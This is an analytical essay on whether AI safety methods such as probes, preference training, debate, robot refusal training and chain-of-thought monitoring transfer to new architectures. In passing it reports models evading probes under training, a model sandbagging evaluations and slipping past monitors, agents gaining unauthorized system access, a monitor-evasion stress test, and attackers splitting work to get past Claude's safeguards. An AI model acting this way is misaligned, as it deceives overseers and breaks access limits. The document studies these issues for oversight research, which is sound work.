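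Probes can keep working after large changes to a model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos then applied the probes, unchanged, to two successors of each model, the developer's chat version and a reasoning model trained on 800,000 examples prepared with the help of DeepSeek-R1.

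The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If rotation were the only change, a probe would keep $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the two groups, where $\theta$ is the angle of rotation. For the reasoning models, that would be 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Across all eight successors, the probes' AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, and on a separate set of prompts it changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

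In one benchmark, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Each successor in the experiment was a single large step from its base model, and hundreds of small updates in a row could move the activations further. No one had designed the training to change the activations the probes read.

A probe can fail quickly when training targets it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used a version of Llama 3 8B without its usual refusals and trained it to lower its score on a harmfulness probe. With a fixed probe, the model's activations moved to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, but the model kept giving harmful answers. When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, harmful answers became much less common. A new probe trained on the resulting model still detected harmfulness about as well as one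 trained on the original model.

Continual learning could similarly make a probe less reliable by accident. If a company blocks an agent's actions whenever a probe flags them, and the agent learns from which actions succeed, training would favor activations that the probe doesn't flag, whether or not the agent's behavior improved. Refitting the probe regularly would help, but each time the company would have to run labeled examples through the current weights of every copy that learns on its own.

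## Methods that need only behaviour, feedback or language

Developers may have to refit a probe whenever a model's weights change. Methods that use only a system's behaviour, or people's judgements of it, don't depend on the network in this way. Some of these methods are older than the chat models that made them famous.

### Learning from comparisons

Preference training began with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognize but can't easily demonstrate or define, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot.

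The system practices in a simulator while people watch pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and pick the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model $\hat r$, learns to predict their choices. It scores every moment of a clip, adds up the scores, and turns the two totals into a probability:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

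Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the clips, $o_t$ is what the system observes at step $t$, and $a_t$ is its action. If the first clip's total is higher by 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the system to earn high scores, and people judge new clips as its behavior changes.

When the researchers used only comparisons collected at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

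On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons per task worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each. The system beat ordinary reinforcement learning at the racing game Enduro but never got past the first level of Qbert. Teaching the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

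The formula doesn't depend on the network's design, and the observations and actions could also be text. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the version for chat models, in which people compare complete answers to the same question, whereas the clips compared in 2017 usually began in different situations. The robots began with random movements, while a chat model has already learned from human writing, and the drift penalty helps to preserve what it learned. Developers now also use far more feedback. LLaDA 1.5, for example, used 500 times as many comparisons as each robot task.

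People can reward only what they can see, and this weakness carries over to every design. The standard robot tasks penalize large turning forces at the joints, but these don't show up in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. People who judge a chat model's answers have a similar problem when a long piece of code contains a hidden flaw.

### A debate about pixels

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to help people judge things they can't evaluate alone. Two AI systems give answers and point out flaws in each other's arguments, and a person decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The method relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

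Go shows why this might work. A novice can't tell whether AlphaZero's move is good, but a second copy of AlphaZero can reply to it. The two copies can then play on until the game ends and anyone can count the score.

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so the first experiment used handwritten digits:

1. Both debaters see a digit, but the judge doesn't.
2. The honest debater names the correct digit, and the liar names a different one.
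3. They take turns revealing one pixel of the handwriting until the judge can see four or six.
4. The judge, a small image network trained on randomly chosen pixels, picks the more likely of the two digits.

Each debater was a search program, not a neural network, and chose each pixel after trying 10,000 continuations of the game. In a harder version of the experiment, the liar didn't have to commit to one false answer and won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

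| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar doesn't commit | Debate, liar commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit accounted for about half of the improvement with six pixels and more than two thirds with four.

The game also made honesty easier than it is in ordinary conversation, where a debater can make things up, because a debater could choose a misleading pixel but couldn't fake one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) applied the method to language models and found that the training made judges more accurate. It also describes a problem from earlier research, in which the dishonest side builds an argument so long and complicated that the honest side can't find a short rebuttal.

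Debate doesn't depend on how the debaters work, but it needs statements that the judge can check. To train a robot, Irving and colleagues would hold a separate debate about each action, which could be very slow.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns and colleagues asked whether a strong model could learn well from a supervisor that makes many mistakes. They trained a small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. The question is how much of the gap between the two models this closes:

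$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student taught by weak model} - \text{weak model}}{\text{student taught with correct answers} - \text{weak model}}$$

In one image experiment, the weak supervisor was 56.6% accurate. A stronger network trained on the supervisor's labels reached 60.7%, which is 58% of the way from the supervisor's accuracy to the 63.7% the network reached when trained on correct labels.

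| Task | Share of the gap recovered with the basic method |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest supervisors, and over 40% in some cases where the two models were closer in size |
| Predicting human preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |
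| Images, ResNet-50 student | 58% |
| Images, vision transformer student | 42% |

Larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less of it in chess. Rewarding the student for trusting its own confident answers raised recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the two models differed most in size. Training a series of models, each slightly larger than its teacher, helped in chess but not in predicting preferences.

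The chess experiment used the same family of language models as the language tasks, so the image experiment is a better test of whether the method works on other kinds of system. Its supervisor, AlexNet, is a convolutional network, and AlexNet's labels helped both a convolutional student and a transformer. However, the researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of each student's existing activations. The lower figure for the transformer is weak evidence about the effect of architecture, because that student was much more capable and had a larger gap to close.

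Weak-to-strong generalization draws out what the student model already knows. A language model has learned a great deal about honesty and harm from its training text, but a system trained only on chess has no such knowledge to draw out. Results were worst on human preferences, the task closest to what a safety team would need. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still describes existing methods as far from recovering the full abilities of strong models. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) extended the approach to long chains of thought, but that version needs a model that reasons in text.

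### What a black-box test measures

A black-box test needs only inputs and outputs, so testers can run it on almost any system. But the same score can mean different things on different systems.

On a test that counts how often a system carries out harmful requests, a low score for a capable chatbot usually means that it refused, but a robot may get the same score because it dropped the object.

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Most of these models build on transformers pretrained on images and text, so they differ from chatbots more in their output than in their layers. The study paired each hazardous task with a harmless one that needs the same movements, such as putting a power bank on a stovetop and putting it on a tray. It also recorded how far the robot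 got in each task.

When the task was to insert an object into a power outlet, a model called NORA succeeded in 34% of attempts and another, VLA-Adapter, in 36%. But NORA was clumsier and probably more dangerous, because it reached the point just before completion in 62% of attempts, compared with 46% for VLA-Adapter. As the models practiced harmless tasks and became more skilled, they also completed more of the hazardous ones, so someone who tested an early version could easily have mistaken lack of skill for caution.

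A model's safety score in one setting may not hold in another, even when the network stays the same. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven leading models five harmful tasks, first as text requests and then as instructions for a robot they controlled. One task was to put a can of compressed air on a burner, and another was to "stab the thing that's not the bread" while a baby doll lay on the table. The models refused 73% of the text requests but only 18% to 25% of the robot instructions in simulation, depending on how they controlled the robot. On a real robot, six of the models controlled the position of the grippers and refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but never refused when it controlled the real robot.

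This is partly because the text requests named the objects, while the robot had to recognize them. GPT-6 Sol never recognized the doll. But refusals in the simulation stayed at 18% even when the researchers told the models what the objects were. Models went along with the burner task in 174 real trials and never mentioned pressure, explosions or flammability, although they bring these up in text.

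Some refusals didn't reflect the trait the test was meant to measure either. Of 69 refusals to stab the doll before the robot had moved, 35 were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant. A robot's refusal rate therefore depends on visual recognition, understanding of consequences and willingness to cause harm. The study used one wording per task and few trials for each combination of model and task, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the drop is too large to be explained by sampling error.

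### Methods that need a system to understand language

Some training methods seem general because they don't use the network's internals, but they assume that the system can read and write.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses a list of written principles to train a language model. The model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to the principles. A model also uses them to choose between pairs of answers, and these choices replace some of the human feedback.

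The judging could carry over to a robot, because the judge and the robot's controller can be separate models. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) used a similar setup. A vision-language model scored each camera frame on written questions, such as how near the closest obstacle was and how much room the robot had to maneuver. These scores trained a second network to estimate danger, and that network guided the controller's training. The controller never received the questions, so in principle it wouldn't need to process language.

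The written questions made the robots more useful but not always safer. In one navigation task, a robot trained with them reached its goal without a violation 54% of the time, compared with 31% for a robot trained only on whether it had collided with something. But its average violation score was also higher, at 6.9 compared with 2.8.

Criticism and rewriting are harder to transfer, because the controller would have to turn a written criticism into a different movement. A game agent would also need someone to translate its positions and moves into a form the judge can process. A judge that receives only images can't enforce a principle about anything they don't show.

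Deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method from 2024, needs written reasoning as well as language. It trains a model to recall the relevant parts of a safety policy in its chain of thought and work out how they apply before it answers. Many robot controllers turn images directly into movements, with no step where this reasoning could happen. A developer could add a language model that reasons about the policy and sends the controller short instructions, but the controller could still carry out a reasonable instruction in a dangerous way. A long chain of thought before each decision would also considerably slow a controller like the one Chen and colleagues tested on a real arm, which ran twice a second.

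A game agent like AlphaZero would need a vocabulary, a written policy and many examples that connect reasoning about the policy to particular moves. A language model that reasons in vectors could still read the policy, but developers couldn't tell from its reasoning whether it had applied the policy.

Confession training, which OpenAI described in 2025, trains a model to write a separate report after its answer, saying whether it followed its instructions and where it took shortcuts. The reward for the report depends only on the report's honesty, so admitting a fault doesn't lower the reward for the answer. To use this method, a robot would need to produce language and connect it to a record of what it saw and did. Developers could give a game agent an extra output for each rule it might break, but this would be closer to a fault detector than a confession, because it could report only faults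 that someone had listed in advance.

A robot can't confess to something it didn't notice, even if it writes fluent English. GPT-6 Sol described the doll as "a white bag-like object", so an honest report from it would say that it had stabbed a bag rather than a doll.

### Safety training for robots

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, argue that developers can't directly apply the safety methods of chat models to robots, because physical hazards are too different from harmful text. They instead trained robots to do as well as possible at a task while keeping safety violations below a limit:

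$$\max_\theta\ J_r(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\theta) \le b_i \ \text{ for every hazard } i$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected task reward, $J_{c_i}$ is the expected cost of violations involving hazard $i$, and $b_i$ is the limit. During training, each cost has a weight that rises while the violations exceed the limit. The hazards included getting stuck in corners, hitting objects that had gone out of view and knocking over fragile items. In simulated homes, the method lowered the total cost of violations by 83.58% compared with the best earlier method, and the robots completed slightly more tasks.

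The argument that chat methods don't apply seems too strong. Zhang and colleagues note that other researchers had already used this kind of constrained training on language models. Zhang and colleagues mainly had to replace the definition of a violation.

Tayal and Nambi criticize the constant trade-off between reward and cost, because it can leave some violations in place while making the robot too cautious elsewhere. Their method instead switches between two goals. When the danger network estimates that the robot can stay safe, the robot trains only on the task. Otherwise, it trains only on getting back to safety. Across five simulated environments, the method reduced the cost of violations by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA, and raised the share of runs that reached the goal without a violation from about 37% to 50%. *SafeDojo* (2026) estimates future safety costs with a learned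 video model, so a robot can train on predicted accidents.

These methods mostly teach a robot to do permitted tasks carefully. Chen and colleagues also trained robots to refuse. The training data contained equal numbers of harmless tasks and refusals. In each refusal, the robot starts to approach the objects and then returns to its resting position. In tests on a real arm, with safe stand-ins for the hazards, a model called π0 completed 39.6% of hazardous tasks before this training and 0.4% after. Its success rate on harmless tasks barely changed, going from 46.0% to 47.4%. In simulation, most of the remaining failures involved pairs of tasks that looked almost the same, such as handing a baby a safe object or a dangerous one. The robots may therefore have learned which scenes to avoid more than why those scenes are dangerous.

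A robot's refusal can also be shallow, as Qi and colleagues found with language models, which often continue a harmful answer once it has begun. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an ordinary controller start a prohibited task in simulation, then handed control to a safety-trained one. Some safety-trained controllers never turned on a prohibited stove when they were in control from the start, but did so every time they took over halfway through. Others left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding.

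To solve this, the researchers trained the robot to keep its arm still and its grip unchanged at every stage of the prohibited task, while it continued to practise permitted tasks. This resembles Qi and colleagues' training on harmful answers that turn into refusals partway through.

| Training | Completed the prohibited task after taking over | Dropped something or had another physical incident |
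|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 12.1% |
| Negative preference training | 31.9% | 19.9% |
| Returning to the resting position | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| Holding still | 1.3% | 0% |

Robots that did not practice the permitted tasks could no longer do any of them. When the robots did practice, their success rate on those tasks fell by only one to two percentage points in the two sets of tasks where the researchers compared the versions.

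The robot controller in Liu and colleagues' experiment produces continuous movements and has no token probabilities, so they had to adapt negative preference training, a language-model method, before they could use it. Their own method needs only the average difference between the movement the robot predicts and the one it should make. But someone still has to decide what a safe response is for each task. Staying still would be wrong for a robot holding a pan over a flame, for example, and the experiment included only tasks where staying still had worked in a trial run.

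## Judging in advance whether a method will carry over

Developers can tell without building a robot that a method based on token probabilities wouldn't run on Liu and colleagues' controller. They can make the same check for other methods and designs, often before they train the new system.

### Four steps

1. List what the method reads or changes, and what it takes for granted. A linear probe reads one vector, at one layer and one token. It also needs labeled examples, and weights that don't change after someone fits the probe.
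2. Trace each item to the layers, the generation loop, the pretraining on text or the way the company deploys the model. The probe's vector comes from the layers, and the loop determines which token to read it at. The labeled examples usually rely on pretraining, because people write them in words and assume the model understands them. Fixed weights are a deployment choice.
3. For each item, ask whether the new design keeps it, offers a substitute or lacks it. Mamba keeps the residual stream, for example. LLaDA has no cheap exact probability for a whole answer, but it offers a bound as a substitute.
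4. Choose the smallest experiment that could prove the prediction wrong.

If the new design keeps everything on the list, the method should work much as before, but otherwise it may not run at all. For example, a method that relies on written confessions can't be used on AlphaZero, which doesn't produce language.

The method may also run once someone has rebuilt part of it. On Mamba, relevance propagation needed a few repairs, while the analysis of the indirect-object circuit had to be redone almost from scratch.

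The most dangerous outcome is that a method still runs but its result no longer means the same thing. A robot can score low on a test of harmful tasks because it is clumsy, and a linear probe can miss facts that a network stores in the magnitude of its activations. Neither failure produces an error message, so a safety team could keep trusting the result.

For this reason, the experiment in step 4 has to include cases where the researchers already know the right answer, such as a hidden side task they gave an agent or a fact they planted in its memory. The experiment can still be small. If a monitor catches 90% of planted cases on the old design, about 60 runs on each design would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70% on the new one, at the usual 5% significance level. Testing two model sizes is better than testing one, because a method can fail on a larger model, as Young's swap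 test did.

### An illustration

The table below applies these steps to a made-up model, so the entries are predictions rather than results. Like today's models, it learned from human writing, generates text from left to right and has fixed weights. But three quarters of its layers are recurrent and the rest use attention, it runs the whole stack four times before each token, and it saves vectors from one session to the next.

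| Method | What it needs | What the new model changes | Likely outcome | Smallest experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring written reasoning | Long reasoning that has to pass through words | More computation before each word, and unreadable notes between sessions | Runs, but finding nothing suspicious means less | Give the model a hidden side task and compare the monitor's catch rate with the memory on and off |
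| Linear probes | A vector at a known place, and labeled examples | Each layer runs four times, and facts can also sit in the recurrent state or the memory | Runs after refitting, but covers only the places probed | Plant a fact in one session and try to read it from the memory in the next |
| Circuit tracing based on attention | Heads whose patterns show where information moves | Most layers have no heads | Can't run on the recurrent layers, where researchers would have to patch states and gates instead | Trace a task with a known answer and check how much of the behavior the circuit restores |
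| Direct preference optimization | The exact probability of a whole answer | The probability now also depends on the memory | Runs after a small change | Train with an empty memory, then test with a full one |
| Black-box evaluation | Inputs, outputs and a system that stays as tested | The memory changes after release | Runs, but the score describes only a fresh copy | Repeat the test after 10 and 100 simulated sessions |

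Direct preference optimization carries over almost unchanged, even though the model is very different from a standard transformer. Looping and recurrence add computation but no randomness, so the probability of an answer is still the product of its tokens' probabilities. The developer only has to treat the saved vectors $m$ as part of the prompt and compute $\log \pi(y \mid x, m)$. But the model computed those vectors with its old weights, and it may start to process them differently as training changes the weights.

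Monitoring written reasoning is the reverse case. The software wouldn't need a single change, but the method would lose much of its value.

The order of the table would change for a different design. Suppose a model kept attention in every layer and stored its memories as text, but wrote by diffusion. Researchers could still study its attention patterns, but calculating exact probabilities for its text would take a lot of compute. It therefore makes little sense to rank safety methods by portability without saying which parts of the design will change.

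The procedure also can't predict what a network will learn. Csordás and colleagues' recurrent networks would all have had much the same design document, but the small ones stored information in a form that standard probes missed.

### If the first dangerous AI isn't a language model

Most of the designs covered so far are still language models, but the first AI capable of taking control from people might not be one. It could store most of what it learns in a memory bank, combine a neural network with symbolic software, or learn to pursue goals before it knows much about the world. It could also be a large group of agents that is far more capable than any of its members.

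Researchers could still reuse much of the safety research on language models directly, and aligned language models could help train and oversee the new system.

Black-box tests and the software that runs them are the easiest to reuse directly. Researchers could also rebuild their "model organisms", models they deliberately train to have a flaw, such as a hidden goal, to see whether an audit finds it. There is reason to expect sparse features even in a very different system, because an AI with broad knowledge needs only a little of it for any one task, so only a few of its parts should have to be active at a time. If a finding doesn't carry over, researchers can often still ask the same question about the new system, and AI coding assistants could make it easy to run the experiment again.

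The evidence from other designs mostly supports this, since probes, patching and preference training have all worked outside transformers. But all the systems in those experiments were neural networks that researchers could train to do specific things, and the argument depends on the new system being one too.

The software for black-box tests would carry over without modification, but the scores can change as soon as the same model controls a robot.

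A system that isn't a language model could differ much more. A questionnaire that reliably identifies sycophantic language models might predict nothing about it. A flaw that researchers train into it might work differently from one that develops by accident. It might also be better at recognizing tests, or at pretending to share its developers' goals during training. These problems seem more serious than a method failing to run, because researchers would notice such a failure immediately.

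Methods for aligning language models could help indirectly whatever the new system's design, because companies will probably use language models to build it. Aligned models could test the new system and monitor what it does, while misaligned ones could sabotage safety work or steer their successor toward their own goals.

But a language model that oversees an unfamiliar system may be able to read only the system's actions. UK AISI reports that experts disagree about whether that would be enough to prevent harm, even with safeguards that block or reverse suspicious actions. The overseeing model also has to be trustworthy, and companies now check that partly by reading models' reasoning, which is becoming less informative. A well-aligned model is also more useful, so it could speed up development of the new system as well as the safety work.

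Direct reuse and indirect help complement each other, because indirect help matters most when the new system is too different for direct reuse. Neither is enough reason for more people to work on aligning language models, since that also depends on what else they could do.

### The sceptics' case

*Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) argues that progress in aligning language models doesn't guarantee progress in aligning AI in general. If a future system doesn't use natural language, there will be no written reasoning to monitor. Interpretability methods might not work outside transformers. If researchers built a capable system from symbolic software with no neural network, they might have to start their alignment work again.

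The point about written reasoning is correct. The point about interpretability is too pessimistic for other neural networks, given the results on Mamba, image networks and the Sokoban player, though most of those models were small. We can learn little about a purely symbolic system from the evidence on neural networks, but the essay considers such a system unlikely.

Its other two objections apply even if AI companies never give up the transformer. The first is that a developer can skip alignment training, and someone else can sometimes undo it. The second is that a system made of aligned models may not be aligned itself. In one espionage campaign, attackers told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a cybersecurity firm and split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks, so Claude never saw the whole plan.

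The four steps above would miss that problem if applied to one model at a time, so they would have to cover the whole system, including the software that assigns tasks and controls how much information each model gets. The essay gives some reasons for hope. Some part of the system has to coordinate the work, and a model in that role might need enough context to recognize what the work is for. More developers might also use alignment methods if they were cheaper.

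### Oversight rests on properties that could disappear

The safety of today's systems depends partly on features that nobody designed for safety and that future systems may lack. This is the main finding of *Loss of Oversight*, for which Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, nonprofits and universities and reviewed the research literature. They conclude that current oversight relies on these contingent properties, which include reasoning in text, a limited ability to game tests, and internal representations that people can interpret.

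The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and concludes that newer methods aren't yet mature enough to make up for the loss. Its summary rates the most serious ones by likelihood and severity. Taylor explains that "likely" means a 55% to 75% chance of reaching the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, informed by the interviews, so they are weaker evidence than measurements. But the test results UK AISI published in December support them.

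New architectures, larger training runs, greater capability and more autonomy can all weaken the properties that safety methods depend on. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will replace reasoning in words.

UK AISI warns that these pressures could compound, and that some of the loss could go unnoticed because nobody routinely tracks many of the properties. It therefore wants developers to state which properties each safety claim relies on and to forecast whether those properties will last, so that safety arguments don't "silently expire". Developers would then be carrying out the first two steps of the procedure for every safety claim before anyone proposes a new design.

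It also recommends using several methods that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, and keeping the most informative evidence out of training so it can serve as an independent check. In the illustration, a single change, vector memory, weakens reasoning monitors, probes and pre-release tests, so a company that relied on all three would have much less protection than it seemed to.

### Industry norms and the dispute over Astra

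In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, recommended four norms for protecting written reasoning:

- Develop standard tests of monitorability, and report the results when releasing a model.
- All else equal, don't train the chain of thought to look nice.
- All else equal, prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long serial reasoning, until interpretability methods offer similar insight.
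- Use monitorability scores when choosing algorithms, data and architectures.

A developer following the last norm might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but made its reasoning much harder to read. The forum chose not to recommend that companies publish internal chains of thought, because public attention would give companies a reason to clean up the text.

The phrase "all else equal" leaves companies a lot of freedom, because other factors are rarely equal in practice. The forum says other considerations may override its advice. It gives the example of process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps and may improve safety even though it requires training on the chain of thought.

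The use of looping in GPT-6 Astra, first reported by *The Information*, was an early test of the norm on architecture. In *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, Kahn (2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. The forum's wording is less strict than a red line. Looping can greatly reduce the computing power each prompt needs, and many business customers complain about costs, so a company could argue that the saving justifies some loss.

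OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several critics worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might copy the technique and take it further. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a similar view, that no company should trade any monitorability for performance because even a small step weakens the norm. That rule would be hard to apply consistently, because better pretraining also makes models harder to monitor, and hardly anyone proposes to stop improving pretraining.

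In a related objection, Pachocki said he expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. OpenAI's own research on pretraining supports him. Architecture still matters because it is one of the few causes a company directly controls, and a company already losing monitorability for other reasons has less of it left to give up.

Instead of restricting designs, developers could repair the damage afterward with training like Bakker and Anwar's. But that wouldn't remove a new design's ability to reason without writing.

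### Verified reporting

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks for disclosure instead of a ban. It would apply to all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes used only in-house. This would let outside scientists study a new design early, when abandoning it would also cost the company less.

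Under the proposal, companies would regularly publish how much unreadable computation their designs allow, and outsiders would verify the reports. Redwood suggests opaque serial depth as the measure. A company could report it as a multiple of the depth of an open model, which would reveal little about its own design. Verifiers wouldn't need to see the architecture. They could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false claims to them.

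A company could also measure whether a new design improves answers given without written reasoning more than its gain in overall ability would predict. Suppose earlier models gained half a point on tests of such answers for every point of overall ability. A new design that raised overall ability by two points should then raise the test score by one. If the score rose by four, the extra three points would suggest that the design itself had made unwritten reasoning easier.

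Companies would share evidence about monitorability too, perhaps every six months, and outside experts would check it and run their own tests. In one proposed stress test, a model tries to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. Researchers first give the model a simple instruction to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and then fine-tune the model to evade the monitor. Fine-tuning matters because a model might deliberately do badly at evasion when only prompted.

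Finally, each company would publish a policy on which designs it considers risky, what evidence would clear one, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. It would also disclose roughly what share of its research effort goes into such designs.

Redwood accepts that this would mean giving up some intellectual property but argues that the public interest justifies it. Companies may object most to the rules on prototypes, which would expose research directions before any product exists. Verification by interview is inexpensive and discreet, but it works only if employees understand the whole design and will speak openly. Measuring depth can also miss unreadable messages between agents, so Redwood wants companies to describe those messages separately.

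### Accountability and what companies have promised

In *Suspicious Minds* (Lawfare, 2026), Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter make a legal case for protecting oversight. They argue that AI undermines accountability when people can't monitor it, and that companies shouldn't gain capability by making their systems harder to scrutinize. They cite a series of incidents in 2026, including one in which OpenAI's agents spent several days gaining unauthorized access to systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

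That incident shows what investigators would lose. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways for OpenAI and outside evaluators to piece together what had happened. Logs of actions can show which systems an agent entered, but they are much less useful for deciding whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or knowingly broke them. That distinction affects what the developer should fix and possibly who is to blame. Written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, however, so a court or regulator shouldn't treat it as a confession.

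OpenAI has made the most specific promises of the companies discussed here. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra calls preserving the monitorability of written reasoning a core research goal. The company monitors all internal use of Astra and similar models, including their chains of thought, and all external use that involves tools. It also disclosed that when testers told Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform on evaluations without detection and sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. According to Kahn, Pachocki has promised to share more about Astra's architecture.

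Pachocki and colleagues describe monitorability as a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, the structured arguments a company makes that a system is safe. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to protect monitorability, but any decline in it also weakens the safety case. draganover notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have published perplexity scores for their pretrained models, and that OpenAI has also published how those scores relate to performance without written reasoning.

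These disclosures are useful, but Redwood wants more. Pachocki's statement about Astra's depth was a social media post without independent verification, and a research goal doesn't commit a company to rejecting any particular design.

Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, called for evaluation and reporting. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns these into a filing to the EU's AI Office. A filing could give the office grounds to ask questions about a new design, but outside researchers could check the answers only if the evidence were also made public.
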